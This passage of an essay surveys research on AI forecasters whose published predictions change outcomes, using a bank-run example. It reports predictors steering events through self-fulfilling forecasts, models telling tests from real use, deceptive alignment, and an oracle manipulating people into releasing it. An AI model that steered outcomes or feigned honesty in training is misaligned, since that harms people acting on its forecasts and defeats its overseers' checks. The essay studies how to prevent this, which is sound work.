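A predictor that searched for the best expected score would announce exactly 70%, even though that forecast would be 20 points too low and cause the most deaths. The patients would get no extra care, 90% would die, and the expected Brier loss would be 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13. Announcing 90% would get them treated, but then only 20% would die and the loss would be 0.65.

Even if a training rule stops a developer from selecting predictors by their live results, customers can still do so. If hedge funds switch to the forecasting company with the best record, and that record is good partly because the company's forecasts move prices, the company will grow. A training rule also cannot guarantee that a predictor will not search, or that it will generalise safely from historical data.

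### Which questions developers train on now

Developers currently train AI forecasters on both already resolved questions and live ones. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems that used resolved questions. Turtel and colleagues trained a model in 2025 on 110,000 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket, and the company Mantic trained a much larger model on about 10,000 resolved questions. In both cases the developers collected the background information beforehand.

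Newer systems learn to do their own research. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. The model searched the web, with filters hiding anything published after each question's cutoff date, and its reward was based on the Brier score. It slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.5, with an average loss of 0.254 against 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets more training from each event by having the model forecast it as of several dates before the answer was known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training with a reward based on the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score.

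Historical questions have a practical drawback. Their answers already exist and may have slipped through the filters or into the model's earlier training. Live questions avoid this. Each evening, the forecaster in Han and colleagues' system receives about 500 questions that are due to be settled the next day. It searches the web and records a probability for each. The following evening, the system looks up the answers, computes the Brier rewards and updates the model. Eight days of this improved the accuracy and calibration of three small models. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, run a similar loop on fresh news from 125 websites. Their forecaster ranked first for three weeks running on FutureX, a public leaderboard of live questions.

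A forecast can affect the answer to a question only if the question is still unresolved and somebody reads the forecast in time. Han and colleagues' system trains on live questions but stores each forecast until the answer arrives. Many of its questions, such as the next day's highest temperature in Dallas, also have answers that a forecast would not change. This training therefore gives little or no reward for steering outcomes. The danger comes when a company sends forecasts to customers and later trains on how those forecasts turned out. It would have good commercial reasons to do this, since its customers' questions are the ones it most needs to get right.

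A developer who wants fresh questions without the incentive could therefore set some aside and publish nothing about them until they are settled. Keeping only the training forecast private would not be enough. Suppose the company publishes 0.99 for the shaky bank while an identical copy of the predictor privately makes the same forecast for training. The published forecast starts a bank run, which earns the private forecast an excellent grade. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner made a similar error by crediting a move with the benefits of an earlier, matching one. If a forecaster can use the web, the developer also needs to monitor its research, because it could influence the outcome by posting a message even if its forecast stays private.

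### A frozen record and no live selection

The strictest version of this policy is the consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues propose. Developers collect a fixed dataset about the world and train the predictor to approach the Bayesian posterior. They define this posterior by starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to every way the world might work, and then giving more weight to the possibilities that explain the data well. The prior and the data together determine one correct probability for each question, which nothing that happens after release can change. The training loss is zero only when the predictor matches all of these probabilities.

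Training may still penalise the predictor for misjudging how an announcement of 0.99 would affect the bank, but never because the bank failed.

The next requirement is that the loss, the update rule and the choice among checkpoints (saved versions of the predictor) do not reward or rank a predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. This applies whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired.

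The part about checkpoints covers a case that is easy to overlook. Suppose developers train ten checkpoints entirely on old records, release each in a different region for a month, and keep the one with the best Brier score. If one checkpoint's forecasts happen to frighten depositors into the bank runs they predict, it may well get the best score. The developers would have carried out population-based training by hand, even though no single checkpoint learned from a live result. The ban requires them to choose using tests on the frozen data instead.

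The ban also covers good consequences. Developers are not allowed to favour a checkpoint because its forecasts kept banks open, since that too would train the predictor to bring about particular outcomes. This makes blindness less protective than it may sound, so preventing harm is left to the harm check. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that removing a reason to change people's preferences is different from giving a reason to preserve them.

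Events after a predictor's release can enter a larger dataset as ordinary evidence for a later training run, which somewhat weakens the separation. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative forecasts, describes outcome feedback loops, in which a decision based on a model's output changes an outcome that later becomes training data. If one predictor's forecasts caused several banks to fail, its successor will train on a record that includes those failures. The ban ensures that the successor gets no reward for causing bank failures. But unless the record also includes the first predictor's forecasts, the successor may learn that such banks usually fail, and its own forecasts may then alarm depositors. And if developers use live results to decide which designs to continue, they bring back selection on real-world effects, though more slowly.

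A frozen record may also give the predictor little reason to model its own influence. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter imagine that a system trained to imitate people from past examples contains a goal-directed part, which decides where to direct attention so as to predict well. During training, this part's choices have visible effects only on the calculation that produces the answer. It could model those effects alone, or also model how its choices change the outside world. The second model is more complicated but explains nothing more in its experience, so they expect learning to favour the simpler one. Their argument seems to carry over to a predictor with a frozen record. It would not carry over to one whose published forecasts affect its later grades, because that predictor's experience would contain evidence of its influence.

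### Shuffling the future

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the requirement, based on symmetry. Every possible history of the world has a probability under the prior. A shuffle rearranges these histories while leaving the past alone and keeping all the prior probabilities the same. The simplest example swaps heads and tails in every fair coin toss after the training data ends. A shuffle usually cannot just swap "the bank fails" and "the bank survives", because the two are not equally likely given the past.

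Write Q(y | x) for the predictor's probability of y given x, and σ for a shuffle. The predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every allowed shuffle,

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

A predictor is consequence-invariant if relabelling the future in both halves of a question does not change its answer. A training loss is consequence-invariant if it is the same for a predictor and its relabelled version. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is just as likely to make a given update as to make the relabelled version of that update. Bengio and colleagues require this of the loss and the process, but not of every predictor produced during training, because an untrained network makes lopsided errors and would almost certainly fail the condition.

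A loss with a hidden reward for bringing about heads would break the rule, because swapping heads and tails would change the grades. Bengio and colleagues argue that the same holds for any loss that rewards preferred futures, though they don't present this as a theorem.

They do prove that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant, and the proof is short. Let D be the frozen record and P₀ the prior. D belongs to the past, so no shuffle changes it. The posterior probability of the shuffled event is therefore

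P₀(σx and σy and D) / P₀(σx and D).

Shuffles preserve prior probabilities, so this equals

P₀(x and y and D) / P₀(x and D),

which is the posterior probability of y given x. The ideal target thus has no preference between futures that the prior treats alike. The result says nothing about accuracy, since a predictor that answers 0.5 to everything passes too. It is also only as neutral as the prior.

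The paper illustrates what invariance prevents with a number that moves one step left or right at each moment. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. (The paper's formula has its inequality reversed, and as printed would turn a forecast of 0.75 into a 25% chance.) Every forecast in that range gives the correct probability, so a predictor could steer the number anywhere without ever being wrong. Live grading would even reward steering, because the expected Brier loss is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 but 0.1875 for a forecast of 0.25 or 0.75.

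If a predictor is invariant under the shuffle that swaps left and right, its push at −5 must be equal and opposite to its push at +5, and it cannot push at zero.

| What the predictor does | Forecast of a right step at −5 | Forecast of a right step at +5 | Passes the mirror test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers towards +10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| Never pushes | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Steers towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
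| Drives the number away from 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that steering towards zero passes the mirror test. Driving the number away from zero on both sides also passes, and would get nearly the best possible live score. The mirror therefore rules out only steering that favours one side, and other shuffles would have to rule out the rest. In a variant where the positions form a circle and the starting point is random, shuffling the starting point makes all positions look alike, so an invariant predictor cannot aim at any of them. In general, the protection depends on how many suitable shuffles exist and whether the predictor's questions can express them, which the paper does not analyse.

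### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Real training stops short of the posterior, so the safety argument also has to cover imperfect predictors. Bengio and colleagues first fix a particular harm. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the harm check in place, would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set amount compared with releasing nothing. They then prove that at every step of training

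probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band of untrained, randomly initialised predictors with similar losses. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within a band. If one untrained predictor in a billion is dangerous at any given loss, and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a million. If training makes them a billion times more common, the bound is 1, which is no help because no probability can exceed 1.

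The proof only adds up the bands, and the safety argument depends on both factors being small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users severely, it might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. In practice the errors could be far from independent, because a single learned habit, such as underrating slow psychological harm, might produce all of them. Predictors that make all 10,000 errors would then be about as common as predictors with that habit.

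Consequence-invariant training supports the argument that C is small. Because it doesn't reward consequences, it doesn't directly favor dangerous predictors, and it can concentrate on them only if they happen to be linked to something it does reward, such as a good fit to the data. This argument is plausible but unproven. Bengio and colleagues assume that C is finite and argue informally that it should be small. They suggest testing whether features visible to the training process, such as the size of its updates, can distinguish dangerous predictors from others with similar losses. If they can, C may be large.

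This argument mostly doesn't cover the shaky bank, which a single badly chosen forecast can ruin. If 1% of predictors would make that mistake, R is at least 0.01, and training that made such predictors ten times more common would raise the bound to 0.1. Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to harms that need many errors or very large ones, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Their method removes the reward for starting a bank run, but preventing an accidental one requires other measures.

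They acknowledge other gaps. Nobody can directly compute C or R, and although finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that R is small, finding none would not confirm it. Sampling is especially hard at low loss, where it matters most, because a randomly initialised network almost never has a loss as low as a trained one. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so it misses hazards that are not evident from the frozen record. It covers only a single predictor, not several that interact. It is still unclear exactly how the ban stated in words relates to the definition by shuffles.

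Readers who doubt that C is small can rely on a simpler result in the paper that makes no assumption about C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and its released answers become as safe as the posterior's would be. This result assumes that training converges and that the posterior's answers are safe to release once they have passed the harm check. It does not guarantee safe answers from a predictor whose training stops before converging, as all real training does.

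## Whether a predictor trained this way will really ignore its influence

Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for steering events, but a predictor might still steer them after release. Training on old records rules out only predictors that forecast those records badly. Many different predictors forecast them well, and their forecasts can start to differ once people read them. Hudson and Treutlein call this problem underspecification.

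Suppose developers train a predictor on bank records from before it existed. The resulting predictor might estimate a bank's chance of failure and report it, search for the number with the best expected score, or plan ahead and pick answers that score well across all the questions it will ever receive. During training, all three kinds earn the same scores, because no answer can affect the banks in the records or change which question comes next, so the honest estimate is always the best choice.

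They stop agreeing at the shaky bank. Suppose the supervisor publishes a new forecast every month for a year, or until the bank fails.

| What the predictor learned to do | Its forecast for the shaky bank |
|---|---|
| Report the chance of failure if nobody publishes a forecast | 0.20 |
| Report a chance that stays correct after publication | 0.02, 0.14 or 0.99, with no preference |
| Get the best expected score on each question | 0.99 |
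| Keep its total error over the year as low as possible | 0.99 |
| Collect as much accuracy as possible over the year | 0.02 |

The last two predictors plan ahead. One minimises its total Brier loss over the year. Announcing 0.99 almost certainly ruins the bank and ends the questions, for an expected loss of about 0.01, while announcing 0.02 every month brings about 11 questions and a total loss of 0.21, so this predictor announces 0.99. The other maximises total accuracy, defined as one minus the Brier loss, added up over all questions. It scores about 10.6 points by keeping the bank open and only 1 by ruining it, so it announces 0.02. The two goals were equivalent during training because the number of questions was fixed. After release, that number depends on the forecasts, so the two goals lead to opposite outcomes for the bank.

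Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect training to produce the honest reporter. All of these predictors have to estimate probabilities, but a score maximiser also has to calculate which number to announce. That extra step never changes the answer on old records, so a training process that favours simple solutions should leave it out. The argument is plausible but not strong, because the step is small for a capable system. Hubinger and colleagues also point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that old records include people who took the effects of their own predictions into account. A system that learns to predict those people learns how that reasoning works.

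### Three axes

Hudson and Treutlein sort the possible results of training by which world the forecast is about, whether the predictor treats each question separately, and which connections it takes into account between its answer and the world.

A factual predictor forecasts the real world, including the effects of its own answer. A counterfactual predictor forecasts a world in which its answer has no influence, for instance because nobody sees it. Both kinds can fit old records, and Hudson and Treutlein do not say which to expect. Developers can encourage the counterfactual kind by training on hidden forecasts. Even then, a predictor that understands the real world can adjust its answers because of their real effects. Since nobody can check what would have happened in the imagined world, training may also favour versions of that world that are easy to predict over accurate ones. Removing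 the predictor's knowledge that people read its answers would be safer than only changing the question, but much harder.

A myopic predictor considers only the current question, so it never gives up accuracy now to get easier questions later. Hudson and Treutlein think myopia is probably necessary for safety and may be close to sufficient. They find it plausible that training produces myopia by default when forecasts do not affect later questions, but they know of no way to guarantee or test for it.

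A myopic predictor can still steer the outcome of the question it is answering, as the score maximiser in the table does. Hudson and Treutlein are fairly hopeful about this because people rarely carry out a plan if the forecast shows it ending badly for them, so forecasts that come true should tend to be ones their readers like. Hubinger and colleagues, who include both of them, draw a gloomier conclusion from the same observation, because the forecast only has to look good and people judge complicated, distant futures poorly. Both works also allow for cases where acting on a bad forecast is sensible for each person but harmful for the group. The shaky bank is one example, since a depositor who reads a forecast of 0.99 is better off withdrawing.

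A predictor's behavior also depends on whether it aims only to report its best estimate or to have its forecast turn out right. With the first aim, it is done once it has answered, but the second gives it a reason to use later opportunities to make the forecast come true. If it forecast in January that the bank would fail within the year, and someone asks about the bank again in June, it could use its June answer to start a run. Old records offer no such opportunities, so training on them cannot distinguish between predictors with these two aims.

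The last axis separates causal from acausal reasoning. A causal predictor considers only the effects of its own answer, while an acausal one also considers what that answer implies about the answers of similar systems. For example, a thousand copies of a predictor might each advise a different group of depositors. If only one copy raises its forecast of a bank run, a few customers withdraw and the bank survives. But an acausal copy may reason that the others, running the same code on the same data, will raise their forecasts too, and that together they will cause a run.

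This undoes much of the protection that myopia provides. A copy could give a slightly worse answer to its own question because that answer is a sign that all the copies are helping one another. Hudson and Treutlein expect acausal predictors to manipulate people subtly over long periods, and causal ones to make blatant self-fulfilling forecasts at critical moments. They hope that training produces causal predictors, since the outcomes in the data stay the same whatever the predictor answers. But a capable acausal predictor would behave identically on that data. The safest predictor would ignore both kinds of influence, but they think such a predictor is unlikely to arise by default and do not know how to train one.

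### The Predict-O-Matic debate

To steer deliberately, a predictor has to recognise that the answers affecting the world are its own. A debate in 2019 was about whether a predictor would recognise this without being designed to. It began in October with *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story by Abram Demski on LessWrong. In the story, the builders of a forecasting machine aim only for accuracy, but the machine ends up interfering with the world. For example, share prices rise because the machine predicts that they will.

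Steve Byrnes, another safety researcher, worried that a system could start giving manipulative answers because of an error in its reasoning. Suppose developers ask it to name a promising material for solar cells, then feed it articles about whichever material it names. It is weighing pyrite against hematite, and articles on pyrite tend to be confusing. It should conclude that naming pyrite will lead to confusing articles. But a system that judges whole sequences by how coherent they are might instead rate pyrite lower and answer "hematite". It would then be choosing its answer partly for its consequences. Byrnes accepts that this breaks the rules of probability and that training does not reward it, but he thinks it could happen as a by-product of habits that training does reward, such as looking well beyond the next word.

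John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, disagreed with Demski's story two days after it appeared. He argues that learning algorithms are "dualists" about themselves. A predictor's model of the world may include a machine that makes accurate forecasts, but the predictor treats that machine like any other object and would need special code to recognise it as itself.

Maxwell also argues that a predictor cannot use its answer as an input while it is still working the answer out. His analogy is a stock analyst who is about to write that a company is overvalued, then realises that the column would make investors sell and so correct the price. The analyst then looks for something to write that would still be true after publication. That check is a separate step that ordinary prediction does not include.

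Evan Hubinger replied that simplicity supports the opposite conclusion. If the training data contain enough information about the predictor, it has to form some model of itself. It would then hold the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its forecasts and in its model of that machinery. A simpler network would use the same machinery for both, and training favours simpler networks. Maxwell answered that this might make a predictor unusually good at guessing its own output, but would not make it aware of itself as an entity.

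Both could be right. A predictor that reuses its machinery could work out that a machine like itself would say 0.99, without using that knowledge to choose its own answer. The reuse would make it able to steer, but it would do so only if it also had a reason to.

Lukas Finnveden noticed that he and Maxwell disagreed partly because they had different kinds of training in mind. Maxwell was thinking of a fixed set of past cases, and Finnveden of a predictor that makes live forecasts and is graded on them. Live grading would select networks that model themselves and find forecasts that come true. Finnveden agreed that this behaviour probably won't appear if developers train only on past cases and then freeze the network. That supports training on a fixed record, though it doesn't settle what a very capable system might work out for itself.

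### Self-consistent forecasts without self-awareness

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how a dualist predictor could still go wrong. Suppose it is forecasting the shaky bank, and its model of the world includes a famous forecasting machine that depositors will listen to and whose forecasts always come true. Its model does not identify that machine as the predictor itself.

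The predictor might first imagine the machine announcing 0.20. That would raise the chance of failure to 0.32, which does not fit the machine's record, so the predictor changes the imagined announcement to 0.32. It continues through the same numbers as the daily updates described earlier until it reaches 0.99, where the announcement matches the resulting chance of failure. Unlike the daily updates, these steps all happen within one calculation, before any depositor has read anything. Maxwell is not certain that a real system would work this way, but a story in which the machine is right is among the most plausible available, so a good search should tend to find it.

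The predictor might instead simulate the machine in detail. That machine would itself be simulating a machine, and so on. At some depth the computing power runs out, and the innermost copy produces an answer without accounting for any forecast. If that copy outputs 0.20, each layer above it applies the reaction function once more, so the final answer depends on how many layers the computing power allows. One layer gives 0.32, two give 0.68 and three give 0.99.

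Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, work out where such a process can settle. Their predictor models its influence correctly but never tries to change the outcome. It moves its forecast p towards its current belief q while treating q as fixed, and then updates q to r(p). With the Brier score, the push on the forecast is

2(q − p) = 2(r(p) − p),

which is zero only when r(p) = p, so the process can rest only at a self-consistent forecast. For the shaky bank, if the steps are small, every start above 0.14 leads to 0.99 and every start below it leads to 0.02.

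Treutlein and Hudson prefer this predictor to a score maximiser because it reports its actual estimate and does not choose among self-consistent forecasts to serve a goal. But at the shaky bank, the calculation's arbitrary starting point would determine whether there is a run.

Hudson and Treutlein suggest breaking the feedback loop by having the predictor imagine a world where a fixed stand-in replaces the machine. This gives a single forecast, but one that depends on the stand-in. The predictor gives 0.02 if the stand-in always outputs 0.05, and 0.32 if it always outputs 0.20. The 0.32 forecast stops being correct once depositors read it.

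A predictor's beliefs about the machine that gives its forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. In an example from one reply to Maxwell, a predictor does not know that it is the metal box on its user's desk. It has no interest in paperclips, but it believes that the box always gives the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how well the user protects them, which depends on what the box says. People who distrust digital storage buy more paper, and therefore more paperclips, so the predictor concludes that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. It gives that answer, which comes true, so it keeps its belief about the box.

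### Blind predictors that read one another

Several predictors can together produce a self-fulfilling forecast, even if each ignores its own influence perfectly. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a predictor that answers as though nobody will see its own forecast, but accounts for people seeing the other company's. For the shaky bank, OpenAI's predictor first gives a 0.20 chance of failure. DeepMind's takes that forecast into account and gives 0.32, OpenAI's revises to 0.68, and DeepMind's revises to 0.99. Once OpenAI's also reaches 0.99, neither forecast changes again. With more predictors, the process takes more steps, and hiding any one forecast makes little difference.

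Hudson and Treutlein's claim that only self-consistent forecasts are stable in this situation is true for the bank but not in general. In the earlier pandemic example, a forecast above one half triggers social distancing, which prevents an otherwise certain outbreak. One predictor could settle on 0 and the other on 1, and each would be correct if people saw only the other's forecast.

A single predictor is not safe from this either. If it imagines a world without itself, people in that world would still want an answer to their important question, so they would build another predictor and ask that one. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a predictor would have to forecast a world with no powerful AI systems, because ignoring only its own answer would not rule out these indirect effects.

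This problem may arise sooner than the others. AI forecasters already search the web, and investors already buy forecasts from several companies. Unless developers filter out rival forecasts, predictors can start reacting to one another without anyone planning it.

### What it would take to keep a predictor ignorant

In *The self unaware AI oracle*, Byrnes proposes designing a system to be self-unaware, meaning that its model of the world gives no special status to the system itself, its parts or its effects. The model could show that a certain company runs a forecasting computer, but not that the system is running on that computer. Byrnes argues that such a system could not plan to deceive people or protect itself, because its model would not include its own ability to act. He suggests labelling some variables as knowledge about the world and others as knowledge about the system, then checking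 mathematically that the two never mix.

One commenter agreed that such a system would probably be safe, but thought that nobody knows how to build one, because knowing that it affects the world often helps a system predict the world, so training will tend to produce that knowledge. Another argued that self-knowledge is the wrong target. Storing the sentence "I am running on this computer" does not make a system dangerous, but choosing its words for their consequences does, whether or not it stores that sentence.

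Developers could try to remove the knowledge from the training data, but they would have to delete reports about the predictor and related models, along with much of what people have written about AI. A third commenter on Byrnes's proposal had worked for a company that anonymised customer data to the European legal standard. The company later found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people. A capable predictor might likewise infer its own situation from the remaining data.

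The alternative is to remove the knowledge from the trained network. Hudson and Treutlein say that this would require strong tools for finding where a network stores its idea of itself, and that it could hurt performance. They do not estimate by how much, but Hubinger and colleagues list some of what self-knowledge helps to predict:

- how people selected the predictor's training data
- what other AI systems will write or do
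- what AI companies and AI researchers will do next
- the predictor's own output, where it appears in the data

The loss would therefore fall mostly on questions about AI, and a weather forecaster would lose very little. But many important questions are now partly about AI. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of a predictor that makes its predictions for a world without AI systems. It might still produce useful safety research, but it could not predict which policies would delay the deployment of dangerous AI.

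Hubinger and colleagues suggest a partial workaround. A predictor can describe what a well-informed person would do in its situation without representing the situation as its own. This may keep some of the usefulness, but the description would have to include the facts that developers had tried to remove.

### How much language models know about themselves

Developers usually make AI forecasters by training an existing language model further, so a forecaster starts with whatever that model has learned about itself. Researchers call a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running "situational awareness". Recent evidence on how much of it language models have is mixed, partly because the studies measure different abilities.

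The ability to tell a test from real use matters most here, because a predictor that had it could answer old questions honestly and steer the outcomes of live ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, with an AUC above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. According to *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), some researchers argued in 2025 that awareness of being tested grows steadily with model size. The classifier results show that information distinguishing tests from ordinary use is present inside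 the models, but not that the models act on it.

Models can also describe some of their own behaviour accurately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on examples of insecure code. The models could then state that their code is insecure, though nobody had trained them to say so. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a second model can predict a model's behaviour better from that model's own explanations of its answers than from explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that training a model to explain itself takes much less data than training it to explain another model.

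These results fit Hubinger's idea that a network reuses its own machinery, but they do not refute Maxwell. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the earlier studies as showing that models predict themselves well because they have access to their own learned concepts, but not that they are aware of their own processing.

Some research casts doubt on how much models know about themselves and their situation. In the experiments that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines, a simple classifier that sees only the input does as well as the model reporting on itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which covers twelve models from six companies, finds that models describe themselves in generic terms. A review of the field, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), calls the evidence on situational awareness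 conflicted. It notes that a model may recognise a public test because it memorised the test, and that models failed situational awareness tasks in one of the better-designed studies.

The sceptical findings offer limited reassurance that a predictor will be blind to its influence, because they mostly concern whether a model has a private view of its own workings. A predictor can steer events without one. It needs only the general knowledge that it is an AI forecaster and that people act on AI forecasts. This information appears many times in the training data of any model trained on recent text. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a forecaster built from a current language model is blind in the strict sense.

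### What blindness does about hidden goals

Inner misalignment is most dangerous when a system with its own goal forecasts honestly during training so that developers will release it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and consider it less likely in predictors than in most other systems. "Satisfy human preferences" is a complicated goal, so training may produce a simpler long-term goal first, and a capable system with that goal could score well by pretending to have the intended one. "Predict the data" is about as simple as a goal can be, so a rival goal has less of an advantage in simplicity. In practice the prediction goal is somewhat more complicated, because the predictor also has to learn what its data are observations of and how to extend that to new cases.

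A deceptive system must also know that it is in training and care about what happens afterwards. Strict blindness removes the knowledge, and myopia removes the motive. If developers could achieve either one, they would prevent this kind of deception, along with any other plan that depends on the predictor foreseeing the effects of its answers.

Hubinger and colleagues expect predictors to acquire this self-knowledge eventually, but later than other systems, because it does little to improve next-word prediction. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its outputs, could make this happen sooner. People plan ahead, so a network needs some capacity for long-term planning to predict them, and reinforcement learning could lead the network to use that capacity for its own planning. This is a concern for current forecasters because several of the training methods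 described earlier reward a language model for its Brier score.

A weaker form of blindness, in which the predictor understands its influence but does not use it, gives much less protection. If training gave the predictor a different goal, it could start using its influence, and its record on past questions might look exactly the same.

Even if a predictor is strictly blind to its own influence, its forecasts can still affect its later ones. For example, it could learn from old records that heavy press coverage goes with failing banks. After release, much of the coverage may be about the predictor's own last forecast, so each alarming forecast leads to another. The predictor needs no knowledge of itself for this to happen. It only has to have learned an unreliable rule, like heading for red objects in the maze.

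A predictor can also pass on another system's goals. Hubinger and colleagues worry about asking one to predict text from a future in which powerful AI systems do much of the writing. If some of those systems are manipulative, an accurate prediction of their writing will be manipulative too, even if the predictor has no goal of its own and no model of itself.

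## Choosing the question: no forecast, a given response, or the world as it will be

Developers can't be sure that a trained predictor will ignore its own influence, but they can also reduce the danger by choosing carefully what to ask it. A supervisor who is worried about the shaky bank could ask any of these questions:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual: how likely is the bank to fail if nobody sees the forecast? | 0.20 |
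| Conditional: how likely is it to fail if depositors withdraw a given share of their money? | 0.02 for 5%, 0.20 for 14%, 0.32 for 20%, 0.99 for 54% or more |
| Self-referential: how likely is it to fail once this forecast is public? | 0.02, 0.14 or 0.99 |

The withdrawal figures are invented, like the rest of the example. Depositors take out 14% of their money with no announcement and 20% after an announcement of 0.20. An honest predictor could therefore answer 0.20, 0.32 or 0.99, depending on how the supervisor words the question.

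### If nobody saw the forecast

Developers can check a counterfactual forecast only in cases where nobody actually saw it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) builds such cases into training. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the predictor is extremely intelligent, that it acts only to maximize its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would manipulate people into releasing it from confinement. Shutting it down before anyone reads its answers would remove its incentive to manipulate them. But if its answers were never graded, it would have no incentive to answer correctly either.

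Their solution is to hide a few answers at random. The predictor answers without knowing whether people will see the answer. Usually they will, and in that case the predictor gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads it. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone for good, which they call an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule. In symbols, the reward is

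R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the predictor's answer, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The predictor is rewarded only for erased answers, which cannot affect the outcome, so its best answer is its honest expectation of F given that nobody reads the answer. Announcing 0.99 for the shaky bank may well start a run, but the predictor gets no reward for that. When the answer is erased, 0.99 has an expected Brier loss of 0.784, compared with 0.16 for 0.20.

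Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network (one hidden layer of 128 neurons) that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a forecast, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its normal value plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would normally make 6 makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the network publishes a forecast of 6.

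The network learned only from erased cases, and its error on those fell to zero. Its mean squared error on published forecasts works out to about 19, because each profit came out 30% higher than the forecast. If the network had trained on the published cases instead, its forecast for this company would have risen from 6 to 10.5, the only forecast that comes true when published. The experiment confirms that the method teaches a network to forecast what happens when its forecasts are not published. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because such a simple network could not plan any.

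The design resembles setting some live questions aside and publishing nothing about them until they are settled. Choosing them at random means the predictor can't learn that only unimportant questions count towards its grade, but important warnings sometimes get erased too. If the system erases 1% of answers, developers get ten graded cases from every thousand questions, and about one bank warning in a hundred never reaches the supervisor.

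The questions also need outcomes that a machine can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Nobody may put an erased question to a second predictor, because the first would then start forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. A missing forecast can itself alarm depositors, so the predictor might learn the chance of failure after such an alarm, which could be higher than 0.20.

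*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a variant that needs no real erasures. The system learns a model of the world from ordinary experience, edits the model so that people always see a blank screen, and picks the answer that would be most accurate in the edited model. Because people can read every answer, the system has to predict how they would react to a blank screen without ever observing it. Holtman suggests learning this from times when people received answers to unrelated questions, which told them as little about the question at hand as a blank screen would.

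*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the kind of predictor LawZero is building, suggests putting the assumption in the question by asking for the probability of an event given that the system immediately deletes its answer. This is easy to do, but the assumption must not contradict the training data. The probability of y given x is the probability of both divided by the probability of x, which is zero divided by zero if the data rule x out. It is unlikely but possible that the system deletes its answer, whereas the records might rule out the assumption that no AI forecast has ever influenced a depositor, and then any number would be as good an answer as any other.

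### Whether the answer describes the wrong world

Heitzig objects to the counterfactual question because anyone who reads the answer is in a world where somebody has read it, and knew when asking that this would be so. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a world the reader was never in. For example, a depositor may read that a bank's chance of failure is 0.20, when the chance after reading is 0.32. Heitzig adds that people consult predictors to be influenced by what they learn, so a question that assumes the influence away misses the point of asking.

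The best reply is that warnings are meant to help people prevent the harm they predict. Holtman remarks that people who ask a predictor to identify future risks want self-defeating prophecies. In the measles example, the baseline forecast was useful because it prompted the vaccinations that made it wrong, while the self-consistent forecast would have hidden how serious the original danger was.

This reply works when the readers want to prevent the event and can. It doesn't work for the depositors, whose attempts to protect themselves cause the failure, or for people who only need to know what to expect, such as a driver choosing a road. Labelling the forecast "assuming nobody reads this" would help a careful supervisor, but a frightened depositor would probably still react to the number.

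Even the supervisor needs more than the 0.20, which shows that the bank is in danger but not whether an emergency loan would save it.

### Given a particular response

Suppose that a published forecast affects the shaky bank only by making depositors withdraw money. Then the bank's chance of failing after a given withdrawal doesn't depend on the forecast. If we specify that depositors withdraw 20% of their money, the bank has the same amount of cash left and a 0.32 chance of failing, whether the predictor announced 0.02, 0.20 or nothing.

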